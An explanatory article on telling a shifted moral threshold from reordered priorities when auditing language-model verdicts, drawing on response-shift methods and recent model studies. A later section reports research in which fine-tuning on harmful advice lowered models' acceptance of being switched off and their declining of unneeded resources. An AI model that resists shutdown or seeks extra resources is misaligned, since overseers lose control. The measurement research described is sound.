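# Telling a shifted threshold from reordered priorities when measuring AI model values

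## Four ways a model's verdicts can change

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral judgements as well as facts. They might ask whether a friend behaved badly or whether a comment breaks a website's rules. To find out what values a model's answers express, researchers often write a set of short cases, ask the model whether the act in each is wrong, and count the verdicts. They repeat this after the developer updates the model, or after someone translates the cases or rewords the prompt (the instructions that come before each case). *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), for example, uses cases in English and Chinese.

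Two sets of verdicts from a model can differ for four reasons. The model may have become stricter or more lenient, or it may have changed its priorities, for example by giving loyalty more weight and harm less, which is arguably more serious. Two other changes can be mistaken for either of these. The model may answer less decisively than before, or it may give each consideration the same weight as before but find different considerations in the case. A small invented example shows how the four changes differ and how easy it is to confuse them by only counting verdicts.

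### Harm and disloyalty

Suppose that only two considerations matter. Let H be 1 if the act harms someone and 0 if it does not, and let D be 1 if the act is disloyal and 0 if it is not. The model condemns the act when the following score is above zero:

z = −1.5 + 2H + 1D

This formula is a summary of the model's behaviour, not something anyone wrote into the model. Researchers get such summaries from regression, a statistical procedure that finds the numbers that best reproduce a set of answers.

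The score z is in log-odds. If p is the probability that the model answers "wrong", the odds of condemnation are p/(1 − p), and z is their natural logarithm, so p = 1/(1 + e^−z). A score of zero means a probability of 50%, and a positive score means the model is more likely to condemn than not. Log-odds are useful because the effects of different considerations can be added together, whereas added probabilities would soon exceed 100%.

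The intercept, −1.5, is the score of an act that is neither harmful nor disloyal, and it corresponds to an 18% probability of condemnation. The weights, 2 for harm and 1 for disloyalty, are how much each consideration moves the verdict. Harm multiplies the odds of condemnation by e², about 7.4, and disloyalty multiplies them by e, about 2.7. Ranking the considerations by weight gives the model's priority order, here harm before loyalty.

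Moving the intercept to the other side turns the rule into "condemn when 2H + 1D is more than 1.5". The threshold, 1.5, is how bad a case must be, with all considerations combined, before the model condemns it. A lower intercept means a higher threshold and a more lenient model.

Two considerations, each present or absent, make four cases. The table gives the score for each case, with the probability of condemnation in brackets, under the original rule and after each of three changes.

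| Case | Original: −1.5 + 2H + 1D | Lower intercept: −2.5 + 2H + 1D | Swapped weights: −1.5 + 1H + 2D | Every number halved: −0.75 + 1H + 0.5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.5 (18%) | −2.5 (8%) | −1.5 (18%) | −0.75 (32%) |
| Disloyalty only | −0.5 (38%) | −1.5 (18%) | 0.5 (62%) | −0.25 (44%) |
| Harm only | 0.5 (62%) | −0.5 (38%) | −0.5 (38%) | 0.25 (56%) |
| Both | 1.5 (82%) | 0.5 (62%) | 1.5 (82%) | 0.75 (68%) |
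| Condemned | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Lowering the intercept to −2.5 halves the number of condemnations. The model now condemns a harmful act only if it is also disloyal. But the order of the cases from worst to mildest is unchanged, and adding 1 to every score would restore every original verdict.

Swapping the weights reverses two of the four verdicts. The model now condemns a disloyal act that hurts nobody and no longer condemns a harmful act that betrays nobody, so the number of condemnations stays at two. Adding a constant to every score cannot undo this, because harm alone would still rank below disloyalty alone.

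Halving every number reduces the model's decisiveness, which is how sharply its probabilities respond to the case. All the probabilities move towards 50%, but no verdict changes, because "condemn when 1H + 0.5D is more than 0.75" is the earlier condition with both sides divided by two. Someone who compared only the intercepts, −1.5 before and −0.75 after, would wrongly conclude that the model had become stricter.

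How researchers collect answers affects whether they notice a loss of decisiveness. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If researchers record one random answer per case, the halved model condemns the innocent act 32% of the time, up from 18%, so it looks stricter on a test made up mostly of innocent acts. It condemns acts that are both harmful and disloyal 68% of the time, down from 82%, so it looks more lenient if those acts make up most of the test.

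A condemnation rate is therefore a poor guide to what has changed. An auditor who tracked only that rate would flag the lower intercept, which cuts the rate from 50% to 25% but leaves the priorities intact, and would miss the swapped weights altogether. With a different mix of cases, though, the swap can change the rate. If a test has three acts that are only harmful and one that is only disloyal, the original model condemns three of the four and the swapped model condemns one. The auditor could then mistake the reordering for leniency.

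### When the model reads the case differently

In the example so far, the model already knows whether harm and disloyalty are present. In real cases, it has to work this out. If an engineer tells a customer about a fault that the company wants to keep quiet, the model has to recognize that this might count as disloyal. A model's reading of a case is its judgment of which considerations are present, and how strongly, before it weighs them.

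*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating the ability to identify morally relevant facts and turn them into considerations from the ability to weigh conflicting considerations. The evidence on the first ability is fairly favorable to current models. When asked to write a marking scheme for the analysis of a case, leading systems included 83 to 89% of the considerations in schemes written by people, and they listed at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations overall. But a model that lists many considerations on request could still leave some out when giving a quick verdict.

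Suppose the weights stay at 2 and 1 but the model no longer detects disloyalty in any case. The disloyal act scores −1.5, the same as an innocent one, and the act that is both harmful and disloyal scores 0.5, the same as a merely harmful one. No verdict changes, but the probabilities do. A researcher who fits a regression to them, using the considerations written into each case, will find a weight of zero for disloyalty. It would be natural but mistaken to report that the model has stopped treating loyalty as morally important, because the model still applies the old weight of 1 when the disloyalty is pointed out.

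The same failure to detect disloyalty has a larger effect when the weights are swapped. The model then condemns two cases, and both verdicts depend on disloyalty, so if it cannot detect disloyalty, it condemns none. The condemnation rate falls from 50% to zero. Anyone looking only at the rate would suspect a much higher threshold, although the intercept has not changed.

A change in how the model reads cases can have exactly the same effect on the scores as a changed threshold. If harm is a matter of degree and the model starts to read every case as half a point less harmful, then with a weight of 2 every score falls by 1 and the fitted intercept goes from −1.5 to −2.5. These are the numbers in the table's second column of scores. No analysis of the verdicts alone could tell the two changes apart, so the researcher needs separate evidence of what the model took the case to contain.

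How much this matters depends on the test. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) contrasts traditional test cases, whose text already highlights the morally relevant features, with new ones where the model must find those features among irrelevant details. Highlighting makes a difference in reading less likely, which helps a researcher who wants to measure weights. But it also removes a difficulty that models face in ordinary use.

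### The same problem in quality-of-life research

Health researchers faced this problem decades before language models existed. They test whether a treatment has improved patients' lives by giving patients the same questionnaire before and after it, but the patients' standards can change in between. After months of chemotherapy, someone may rate nausea as mild when they would once have rated the same nausea as severe. This is called response shift. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, trace it to work on organisational change by Golembiewski and colleagues and to education research by Howard and colleagues, who proposed the term to explain why people's questionnaire scores disagreed with their interviews.

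Sprangers and Schwartz combined these ideas in 1999 and distinguished three kinds of shift. Recalibration is a change in the respondent's internal standards. Reprioritization is a change in how important the respondent finds the different parts of life, such as physical health or friendships. Reconceptualization is a change in what the respondent takes "quality of life" to mean in the first place. The first two are close relatives of a changed threshold and changed weights. The third is a looser match for a changed reading, since it concerns what belongs under a concept and not what is present in a particular case. (Engineers often use "recalibration" for a repair, such as moving a threshold to correct a model's output, so the word can mislead anyone who reads across the two fields.)

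In 2005 the psychologist Frans Oort turned the three kinds into something a statistician could test. Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures*, give the model behind the method as one line for each question:

y = τ + λη + ε

Here y is the patient's score on one question at one time, and η (eta) is what the questionnaire is meant to measure, such as physical health, which can't be observed directly. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when η is zero. The factor loading λ (lambda) is how strongly the score follows η, and ε is error. Oort's method estimates these numbers before and after treatment and looks for differences. A changed intercept indicates recalibration, and a changed loading indicates reprioritization. A loading that is zero at only one of the two times indicates reconceptualization, because the question has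 joined or left the group that measures η.

The method also has a rough counterpart to decisiveness. Oort treated a change in the size of the errors as a second, "non-uniform" form of recalibration, which Sébille and colleagues describe as a stretching or shrinking of the response scale.

Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, describe a four-step procedure. The researcher first finds a model that fits the answers at both times, then forces all the loadings and intercepts to be equal across the two. If the fit becomes clearly worse, something has shifted. In the third step, the researcher frees the loadings and intercepts one at a time to see which improves the fit most. In the last step, the researcher compares average health before and after, allowing for the shifts. The search in the third step requires judgement,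 because two different changes can improve the fit equally well, and freeing one can make the other unnecessary. Verdam and colleagues recommend trying several orders of search and checking which shifts keep appearing.

*Response shift after coronary revascularization* tested for these changes in heart patients. Forcing the measurement parameters to be equal over time made the fit significantly worse, and a search found two that had changed. Limits on daily roles had a larger loading on physical health at follow-up, which is reprioritization. The intercept for vitality was lower, which is recalibration. Both effects were small, at 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations.

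The algebra also explains why an average can hide a change of priorities. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2015), in *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change*, split the change in a question's average score into three parts:

change in average = (τ₂ − τ₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)κ₂ + λ₁κ₂

The subscripts mark the first and second measurements, and κ (kappa) is the average of η, set to zero at the first measurement. The first part is recalibration, the middle part is reprioritization and the last is true change in health. The middle part is multiplied by κ₂, so if average health has not changed, κ₂ is zero and so is the middle part, however much the loading has changed. Reprioritization then can't be detected from the patients' average score, just as the swapped weights couldn't be detected from the condemnation rate.

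### What the method cannot settle

Critics of Oort's method mainly object that it detects a mismatch without identifying the cause. Sébille and colleagues give the example of patients who rate their most acute pain lower at follow-up, although their pain in general has hardly changed. These patients may have got used to acute pain, which would be recalibration. They may instead have taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain, in which case their standards are the same and the pain really is less. Either explanation would produce the same ratings. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, conclude that the statistical methods supply a necessary but never sufficient condition for response shift. They want researchers to rule out rival explanations and to interview at least some patients about how they arrived at their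 answers.

I would expect this objection to weaken when the respondent is a language model, but it does not go away.

A painkiller changes the pain itself, but the researcher can keep the text of a case identical at both measurements. The model's reading of that text can still change. If the model now interprets the same words as describing less harm, its verdicts change in the same way that pain ratings change after a painkiller.

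Fixed cases also help with another weakness of the method. Sébille and colleagues list among its assumptions that only a minority of the questions have shifted. The method needs this assumption because, if every intercept rises by the question's loading times a constant c, the result, τ + λc + λη, is the same as τ + λ(η + c). A patient who has become more stoical about everything is then indistinguishable from one who has become healthier. With a language model, the cases have not improved or worsened, so a uniform change of this kind must lie in how the model treats them.

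The result can also depend on which direction of causation the researcher assumes. In Oort's equation, a patient's pain score is a symptom of underlying quality of life. Testa and colleagues tried the opposite assumption, that pain and fatigue help determine quality of life, on questionnaires from 258 people with colorectal cancer. Under Oort's model, the loading of pain went from −1.25 to −0.97, a sign of reprioritization. When they modelled pain and fatigue as causes, they found no response shift. The estimated improvement in quality of life was similar under the two models, at 3.87 and 3.53 points out of 100. The second model is closer to the harm and disloyalty example, where the considerations produce the verdict, so Oort's procedure is more useful for understanding the problem than as a method to copy.

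*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* pooled 171 studies and found response shift in about one in five tested effects. The choice of method explained much more of the variation than the patients' age, sex or illness did. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found 89 studies with enough information to compare conclusions before and after allowing for response shift. At least one conclusion changed in 61 of them. The affected conclusion was usually about the size or statistical significance of a change in health. Only 8% of the studies showed an effect on a decision, such as whether a treatment works.

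### Criterion and sensitivity

Psychologists who study perception and memory make a related distinction using signal detection theory. In this theory, a person deciding whether they have seen a face before answers yes when the strength of the evidence reaches a certain level, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates old faces from new ones. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares one person who is right 84% of the time with another who is right 74% of the time. Their sensitivity is identical, but the second says yes more readily. The criterion corresponds to the threshold, and sensitivity is nearest to decisiveness. Because the theory puts all the evidence on a single scale, it doesn't separately represent two considerations trading weights.

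A measured criterion can shift because perception has changed, even if people decide in the same way as before. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers judging whether lines were long or short under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The simulation changed only the perceived length and kept the decision rule fixed, yet the measured criterion shifted and sensitivity did not change. In the earlier example, the missing half-point of harm plays the same role as the change in perceived length.

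The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) flashed an unexpected red line at people who were busy with another task, and 28.6% of them said they had noticed nothing unusual. When those people were asked to pick a side anyway, 63.6% chose the correct one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As a group, they had taken in more than they reported. Likewise, a model that leaves disloyalty out of its explanation may still have given it some weight in the verdict, so a researcher who asks the model what it saw in a case has to allow for a threshold in what it reports too.

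## Collecting verdicts that can separate the explanations

The harm and disloyalty example could expose a swap of priorities because it included every combination of the two considerations and gave the exact probability of each verdict. With a real model, researchers have to construct the combinations and estimate the probabilities themselves. They choose the cases, the question, the form of the answer and the number of repetitions, and a poor choice of any of these can make two of the four changes look the same.

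### Cases in which the considerations vary separately

Suppose a researcher gathers workplace disputes in which every act is either both harmful and disloyal or neither. The original model (−1.5 + 2H + 1D) gives the acts that are neither a score of −1.5 and the others a score of 1.5. The model with swapped weights (−1.5 + 1H + 2D) gives the same two scores, and so does a model with a weight of 3 on harm and 0 on disloyalty. These cases can show that the two weights add up to 3, but not how the 3 is divided between them, however many cases of these two kinds the researcher collects.

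A handful of exceptions makes the weights possible to estimate, but not precisely. Take 100 cases, of which 48 are both harmful and disloyal, 48 are neither, two are only harmful and two are only disloyal. The correlation r between harm and disloyalty is then 0.92. In ordinary linear regression, such a correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²), which is about 6.5 here. The researcher would need roughly 650 of these cases to match the precision of 100 cases spread evenly over the four combinations. (Regressions for yes-or-no verdicts behave similarly, though the exact factor differs.)

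A factorial design removes the correlation. The researcher writes a case for every combination of considerations and uses each combination equally often. This also shows whether harm and disloyalty together count for more than the sum of their separate weights. But each added consideration doubles the number of combinations, so five considerations need 32 cases and ten need 1,024. Researchers can use a carefully chosen fraction of these cases if they assume that interactions among three or more considerations are negligible.

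Natural dilemmas are more realistic, but their considerations tend to occur together, often because the conflict between them is what makes the case a dilemma. An employee who exposes a dangerous product is disloyal and prevents harm by the same act. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used 20 established dilemmas on topics like assisted dying and the redistribution of wealth. In each one, the model can favor doing harm or breaking a rule for the greater good, or it can favor keeping the rule. Because the benefit always occurs with the broken rule, we can't estimate separate weights for them from the answers. This did not matter for Huang, who wanted to vary the question and keep the stories fixed. Estimating weights would require other cases, or labeling what each natural dilemma contains and hoping for enough variety. Familiar dilemmas may also have appeared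 in the models' training data.

Considerations can also be tied together in constructed cases. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models to divide a probability between two hospital patients according to who should have priority for treatment. Treatment had an 85% chance of working for Person A and an 82.5% or 78.75% chance for Person B. The researchers then added a sentence with a social contrast, for example that Person A has no dependents and Person B is a primary caregiver. This often shifted probability towards Person B. But the caregiver was always listed second and always had the weaker prospects, so caregiving might explain little of the shift.

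To find out, they ran a mirror version in which Person A had the attribute. GPT-5-mini's probabilities moved towards Person A in all 32 combinations of conditions, which is strong evidence that the attribute was responsible. The evidence is weaker for the other models: the movement reversed in 23 of 32 combinations for Kimi K2.5, 18 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 13 for GPT-5.2. Person B was still both second on the page and clinically weaker in the mirror version, so the results cannot show how much each of those two factors mattered.

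Wording needs the same control. When Gibson and colleagues replaced "lower-income background" with "disadvantaged background", GPT-5-mini switched its recommendation to Person B in 94% of runs, up from 68%. The two phrases describe much the same circumstances, but the second implies an injustice. If a test used the first phrase and its translation used the second, a researcher could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in how much weight the model gives to poverty.

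The cases also have to be close enough to the threshold for a change to be visible. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises one of 95% only to 98%. In the medical study, the social information shifted recommendations most when Person B's expected benefit was half a year of healthy life below Person A's. It shifted them less when the gap was 1.25 years, and made no meaningful difference in trial runs with a gap of five years. A test made up of obvious wrongs could therefore miss a considerable change in either the threshold or the weights.

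### Single verdicts and forced choices

A single verdict asks whether one act is wrong. A forced choice presents two acts and asks which is worse. If the model compares the two acts by their scores, the log-odds of choosing the first are the difference between the scores:

(intercept + 2H₁ + 1D₁) − (intercept + 2H₂ + 1D₂) = 2(H₁ − H₂) + 1(D₁ − D₂)

The intercept appears in both scores, so it cancels, and the threshold drops out with it. The table shows the effect on the earlier example, using one act that is only harmful and one that is only disloyal.

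| Model | Condemns the harmful act | Condemns the disloyal act | Picks the harmful act as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 38% | 73% |
| Lower intercept | 38% | 18% | 73% |
| Swapped weights | 38% | 62% | 27% |
| Every number halved | 56% | 44% | 62% |

The forced choice gives the same result for the original model and the more lenient one, so it can't detect a changed threshold, but it is a good test of priorities. If condemnations fall and the forced choices haven't changed, the relative weights are probably intact.

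Differences in how the model reads the acts can still look like a shifted threshold or reordered priorities. If the model reads every act as half a point less harmful, both scores fall by 1 and the forced choice stays at 73%, as would happen with a higher threshold. If it fails to notice the disloyalty, the disloyal act's score falls to −1.5 and the model picks the harmful act 88% of the time, as if it gave loyalty less weight.

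The algebra also assumes that the model applies the same weights to two acts side by side as it does to each alone, and researchers should test this. For example, the model might treat a betrayal as trivial when it appears next to an injury. A forced choice can also have its own intercept if the model tends to pick whichever act comes first. Asking every pair in both orders and averaging the answers removes most of this order bias.

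### One conversation or two

Researchers use the word "paired" both for putting two acts in one question and for asking two questions in one conversation. Gibson and colleagues studied the second. In their paired version, the model first divided the probability on clinical facts alone, then received the social information in the same conversation, where it could see its earlier answer. In the independent version, the model received the clinical facts and the social information in a new conversation with no earlier answer. Both versions asked about two patients, so the comparison does not test single verdicts against forced choices.

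The same facts often had a different effect depending on whether the model could see its earlier answer. Of the 32 comparisons across four models and eight attributes, 16 showed a statistically clear difference. In 11 of these, the social information moved the model further towards Person B when the earlier answer was visible. GPT-5-mini changed the most. Learning that Person B was a caregiver raised the rate at which it recommended that patient by 81 percentage points in a continuing conversation and by 2.5 points in a fresh one. For a lower-income background, the increases were 64 and 2.5 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly did the opposite, shifting more in fresh conversations, as if its first answer had anchored it in continuing ones.

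Gibson and colleagues suggest that a model may take a new sentence as a hint that the sentence is supposed to matter. Their control experiments support a limited version of this. Repeating the question word for word caused no systematic shift, and neither did telling the model that one patient had an even case number and the other an odd one. So asking a second time is not enough to cause a shift, and the new information has to look relevant.

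Fitting weights to GPT-5-mini's answers in continuing conversations would suggest that it cares a great deal about caregivers, but fitting them to its answers in fresh conversations would show almost no weight there. If the explanation about hints is right, the difference comes more from how the model reads the case than from its weights, because the continuing conversation makes the same fact seem more pertinent. Either way, a researcher who compares two versions of a model has to question both in the same way. Fresh conversations are better for estimating weights, because no earlier answer can influence the verdict. In small checks on the two most influential attributes, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such effect even when they could see their earlier answers.

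The study also shows why it is better to record probabilities than verdicts alone. In this study, a verdict flips when the probability for Person B crosses 50% between two conditions. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in the study when Person B was a caregiver, but its recommendation flipped in only 19% of runs, because Person B often started well below 50%. Probabilities also take fewer runs to measure precisely. In a pilot with GPT-5-mini, they varied so little between runs that 20 runs could estimate the average shift to within about 1.4 percentage points, while a flip rate near 50% would still be uncertain by about 22 points either way.

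### What a yes or a no contains

When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of this?", it gives a verdict, but it also picks a particular word and the option printed first. A bias toward that word or position can be mistaken for a moral view. If a new version of the model has a slightly stronger bias toward the word "yes", it will seem stricter than the old version when the question is "Is this wrong?" and more lenient when the question is "Is this acceptable?"

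Huang designed a set of questions to separate these influences and used it to test ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each of the study's 1.35 million calls was a fresh conversation. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care, so the main results use only the other 18 dilemmas.

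The procedure begins with ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. The model rates how acceptable it is to break a rule for the greater good, on a scale such as 0 to 10, and in a separate conversation it rates keeping the rule. Huang repeated this with 12 combinations of scale, wording and direction, converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1, and subtracted the average for keeping the rule from the average for breaking it. The difference is the graded stance θ (theta), which runs from −1, for keeping the rule, to +1, for the greater good. If a model rates breaking the rule at 0.7 and keeping it at 0.4, θ is 0.3. Changing the form of the rating question moved θ by 0.10 to 0.21 on average, depending on the model, while changing the form of a yes-or-no question could shift the answers by as much as 0.9.

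Next comes the flip pair, two questions about the same decision that differ in a single word. One asks "Do you approve?" and the other "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model favors the greater good when "yes" expresses that view, and p₋ the probability when "no" expresses it. Two simple sums then separate the view from the habit:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

A model that favors the greater good 70% of the time under both questions has a stance of 0.4 and a pull of zero. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time whatever the question has p₊ = 0.7 and p₋ = 0.3, which gives a stance of zero and a pull of 0.4.

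This pull still mixes the word with its position. So Huang asked each pair twice, once with "yes" printed before "no" and once after. Half the sum of the two pulls is the part that follows the word, and half the difference is the part that follows the position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull of any configuration, −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of that, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 was a pull towards the option printed last. A conventional test would have recorded a model that disapproves of nearly everything and also declines to oppose it. (Many of this model's answers did not fit the required format, so the exact sizes are less certain than the direction.)

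Yes-or-no questions still leave one ambiguity, because saying "yes" always coincides with affirming the proposition. A researcher can't estimate separate effects for the two, just as they can't estimate separate weights for harm and disloyalty from cases where those always coincide. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters. The model had to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Huang also varied which option was printed first and whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". Across the eight combinations, the letter, the position, the moral stance and the act of affirming all vary independently.

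With its reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had a pull of −0.08 on the ordinary flip pair, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When it answered with letters, its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42, the largest in the study. It tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, both that it approved and that it opposed. Reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no" could not have revealed this, because affirming always means "yes" in that format.

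It is less clear why the two effects nearly cancel in the yes-or-no version. If they simply add, Luna must also have a pull of about −0.45 against the word "yes", enough to offset its tendency to affirm. But when Huang used ordinary words as labels, the Claude models favored "no" and Luna's pull ran in the opposite direction, which does not fit a pull against "yes". Changing the labels from words to letters may have altered how Luna answered in some other way.

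The +0.42 also depends on how Huang reversed the question. When the question changed only between "approve" and "oppose", Luna's pull reappeared with several other sets of labels, at +0.16 to +0.42. When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to propose the opposite course of action, the +0.42 shrank to +0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28, and the ordinary yes-or-no pull grew from −0.08 to −0.35. Luna's bias is real under the first kind of question, but +0.42 is not a fixed property of the model.

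### Separating a shifted threshold from a loss of decisiveness

A pull of zero can mean that wording has no influence, or that the model is too sure of its answers for the influence to show. To tell these apart, Huang fitted the following formula to each model's flip pairs:

p± = sigmoid((θ ± m)/s)

The sigmoid converts log-odds to probability, as before. The number m is how far the wording moves the point on the scale of θ at which the model is undecided, so it acts as a temporary shift in the threshold. The number s sets the width of the range of θ over which the probability rises from near 0 to near 1, so a small s means a decisive model.

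If m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the two questions give 62% and 38% on a dilemma where θ is zero, a pull of 0.24. Where θ is 0.8, they give 99% and 97%, so the pull is almost zero although m is the same. The average pull therefore depends on which dilemmas the researcher chose. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a pull near zero, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close to its undecided point, so the test could have revealed a bias. Gemini 3 Flash also had little pull, but only three dilemmas were close enough to be informative, and on those three the wording affected its answers.

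Claude Haiku 4.5 illustrates how decisiveness complicates a comparison between two conditions. When Huang turned on the model's reasoning, the m for the answer word shrank by 59%, from −0.42 to −0.17. But s also fell, from 0.375 to 0.14, so the effect of the wording in log-odds, m/s, hardly changed, going from −1.11 to −1.21. From the same answers, an analyst who worked only in log-odds would report that reasoning had not reduced the model's susceptibility, while one who worked on the scale of the ratings would report a large improvement.

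Huang tested the formula by using it to predict Haiku's answers to ten new dilemmas before looking at them. The average pull towards the word "no" was −0.49, compared with a prediction of −0.44. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and predicted and observed pulls had a correlation of only 0.20. The formula summarises a model's behaviour over a set of dilemmas reasonably well, but it is much less reliable for any one of them.

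It also doesn't include weights, since it treats each dilemma's θ as given. A change of priorities would have to show up as a different pattern of θ across dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash has such a pattern. It scored +0.99 on a dilemma that takes place in Rwanda, where the other models averaged −0.67, but it disapproved of Robin Hood's thefts as much as the others did. No single shift in the threshold could produce both results. Huang read a sample of the raw answers and found that the model's explanations matched its ratings, so the pattern did not come from an error in recording them.

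Researchers can also avoid a fixed answer format altogether. Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify it. Both classifiers recognized a decision in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers, and they never disagreed about its direction. These decisions correlated strongly with the graded stance, typically at 0.87 across dilemmas. Ratings and free text therefore look safer than a bare yes or no for estimating weights.

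### How much an unchanged model differs from itself

A model's answers are partly random, so some will flip between any two rounds of testing. The noise floor is the difference between two rounds when the model hasn't changed. Huang repeated a large number of identical questions days or weeks apart, under the same model names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%, but Luna only 85.6%. Luna's average stance still moved by only 0.001, because flips in the two directions cancelled out. Anyone who counts flips first needs to know how often the model under test changes its answers to identical questions, since this rate differs so much between models.

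*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this problem with a method for detecting whether further training has changed a model's tendencies, such as whether it declines resources it doesn't need (which Kaplan calls the self-interest test) or accepts being switched off. Each of these two tests had 30 questions in six phrasings. Another model classified the replies, and the score was the percentage it labelled as aligned, meaning safe and cooperative.

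Kaplan put every question to every model twice and compared the two rounds. This is a null test, because the true difference is zero. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Of 40 such comparisons, two gave a 95% interval that excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance. The method therefore produces false positives no more often than it should.

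A method that never reported a change would pass that test too, so Kaplan also created changes of known strength. Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, and always compared the result with a copy of the same model trained only on correct answers. Otherwise, the general effects of further training would have distorted the result. Training on correct medical advice alone made Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the study, refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests.

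The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and the effect of training depended on whether it did. After training on material that was 75% harmful, its self-interest score fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, well within the noise. The same trained model's score fell by 30.4 points with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the score dropped clearly only when 90% of the training material was harmful.

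Part of the gap arises because, with reasoning on, the model gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time after training on correct advice, and near the top of the scale a given change in log-odds makes little difference to the percentage. With reasoning off, the score fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, a drop of about 1.7 in log-odds. Roughly, the same drop from 96.6% would lead to 84%, a fall of 12 points, which Kaplan's method would easily have detected. So reasoning must have counteracted most of the change, since starting near the top of the scale would not have hidden it. In a follow-up experiment, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) cut the drift from 21 points to 5.

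The results of testing a reasoning model therefore apply to one reasoning setting, and a researcher who compares two versions should hold the amount of reasoning fixed. Requesting the same amount does not guarantee this. When Huang set Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a low level of reasoning, the model did no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

### Averages that conceal a change

A preliminary version of Kaplan's test covered seven tendencies, and its overall score did not show the effect of training on entirely harmful advice because the tendencies that changed less diluted it. The overall score fell by 2.6 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.4), while self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the drop in acceptance of oversight was only borderline significant.

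A tendency that stands out in a small study may do so partly by luck, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two tendencies and retested them. Self-interest then fell by 12 points. Someone who fits weights for ten considerations and reports the one that moved most would need the same precaution.

Separate scores show where a change occurred, but not what kind of change it is. A lower self-interest score could mean the model now gives more weight to its own advantage, or that it needs less justification before it accepts extra resources. It could also mean the model no longer recognizes that the access it is offered is unnecessary. To separate these explanations, Kaplan's questions would have to vary the size of the advantage and the quality of the justification independently, as a factorial design does.

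### Why "no change" needs a number

A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. Kaplan reports two figures to deal with this. One is the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would catch 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The minimum detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

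The other figure is the equivalence bound, which is how large a change could still be present when a test has detected none. Kaplan takes the 90% interval around the measured change and finds the smallest range centered on zero that contains it. The interval is 90% because the method tests each side separately at the 5% level. For Qwen with 75% harmful training and reasoning on, the measured change was −1.2 points and the standard error was about 1.1. The 90% interval therefore runs from roughly −3.1 to +0.7, and the bound is about ±3 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the result was also "no detectable change", but the data could not rule out a change of 5 points. A report that gave only statistical significance would not show this difference.

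Even a careful bound covers only the sources of noise included in it. The ±3-point bound leaves out differences between the servers that ran the model, which alone moved scores by up to 3 points. It also applies only with reasoning on, since the same model had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. Kaplan used ±5 points as the standard for a negligible change but did not set it before taking the measurements. This weakens the claim that a result met the standard, because a researcher who picks a standard afterwards can always pick one that the result satisfies.

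Collecting more answers does not necessarily tighten the bound. Six phrasings of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Huang did the same with dilemmas, so the 1.35 million model calls still amount to a sample of 18 dilemmas. Most of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons came from the tested models' own variability and only 2 to 16% from the model that classified the replies, so money is better spent on new questions than on a better classifier.

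For a claim about priorities, the researcher can use the weights to choose a suitable bound. In the harm and disloyalty example, harm outweighs loyalty by 1, so the order reverses only if the difference between the weights falls by more than 1. Suppose a comparison of two versions estimates that the difference has fallen by 0.4, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 0.6. The change is not significant, but the interval includes falls large enough to put loyalty first. If the interval ran from a fall of 0.8 to no change, the researcher could reasonably say that harm still comes first, even though its lead had probably shrunk.

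## Fitting and comparing regression fingerprints

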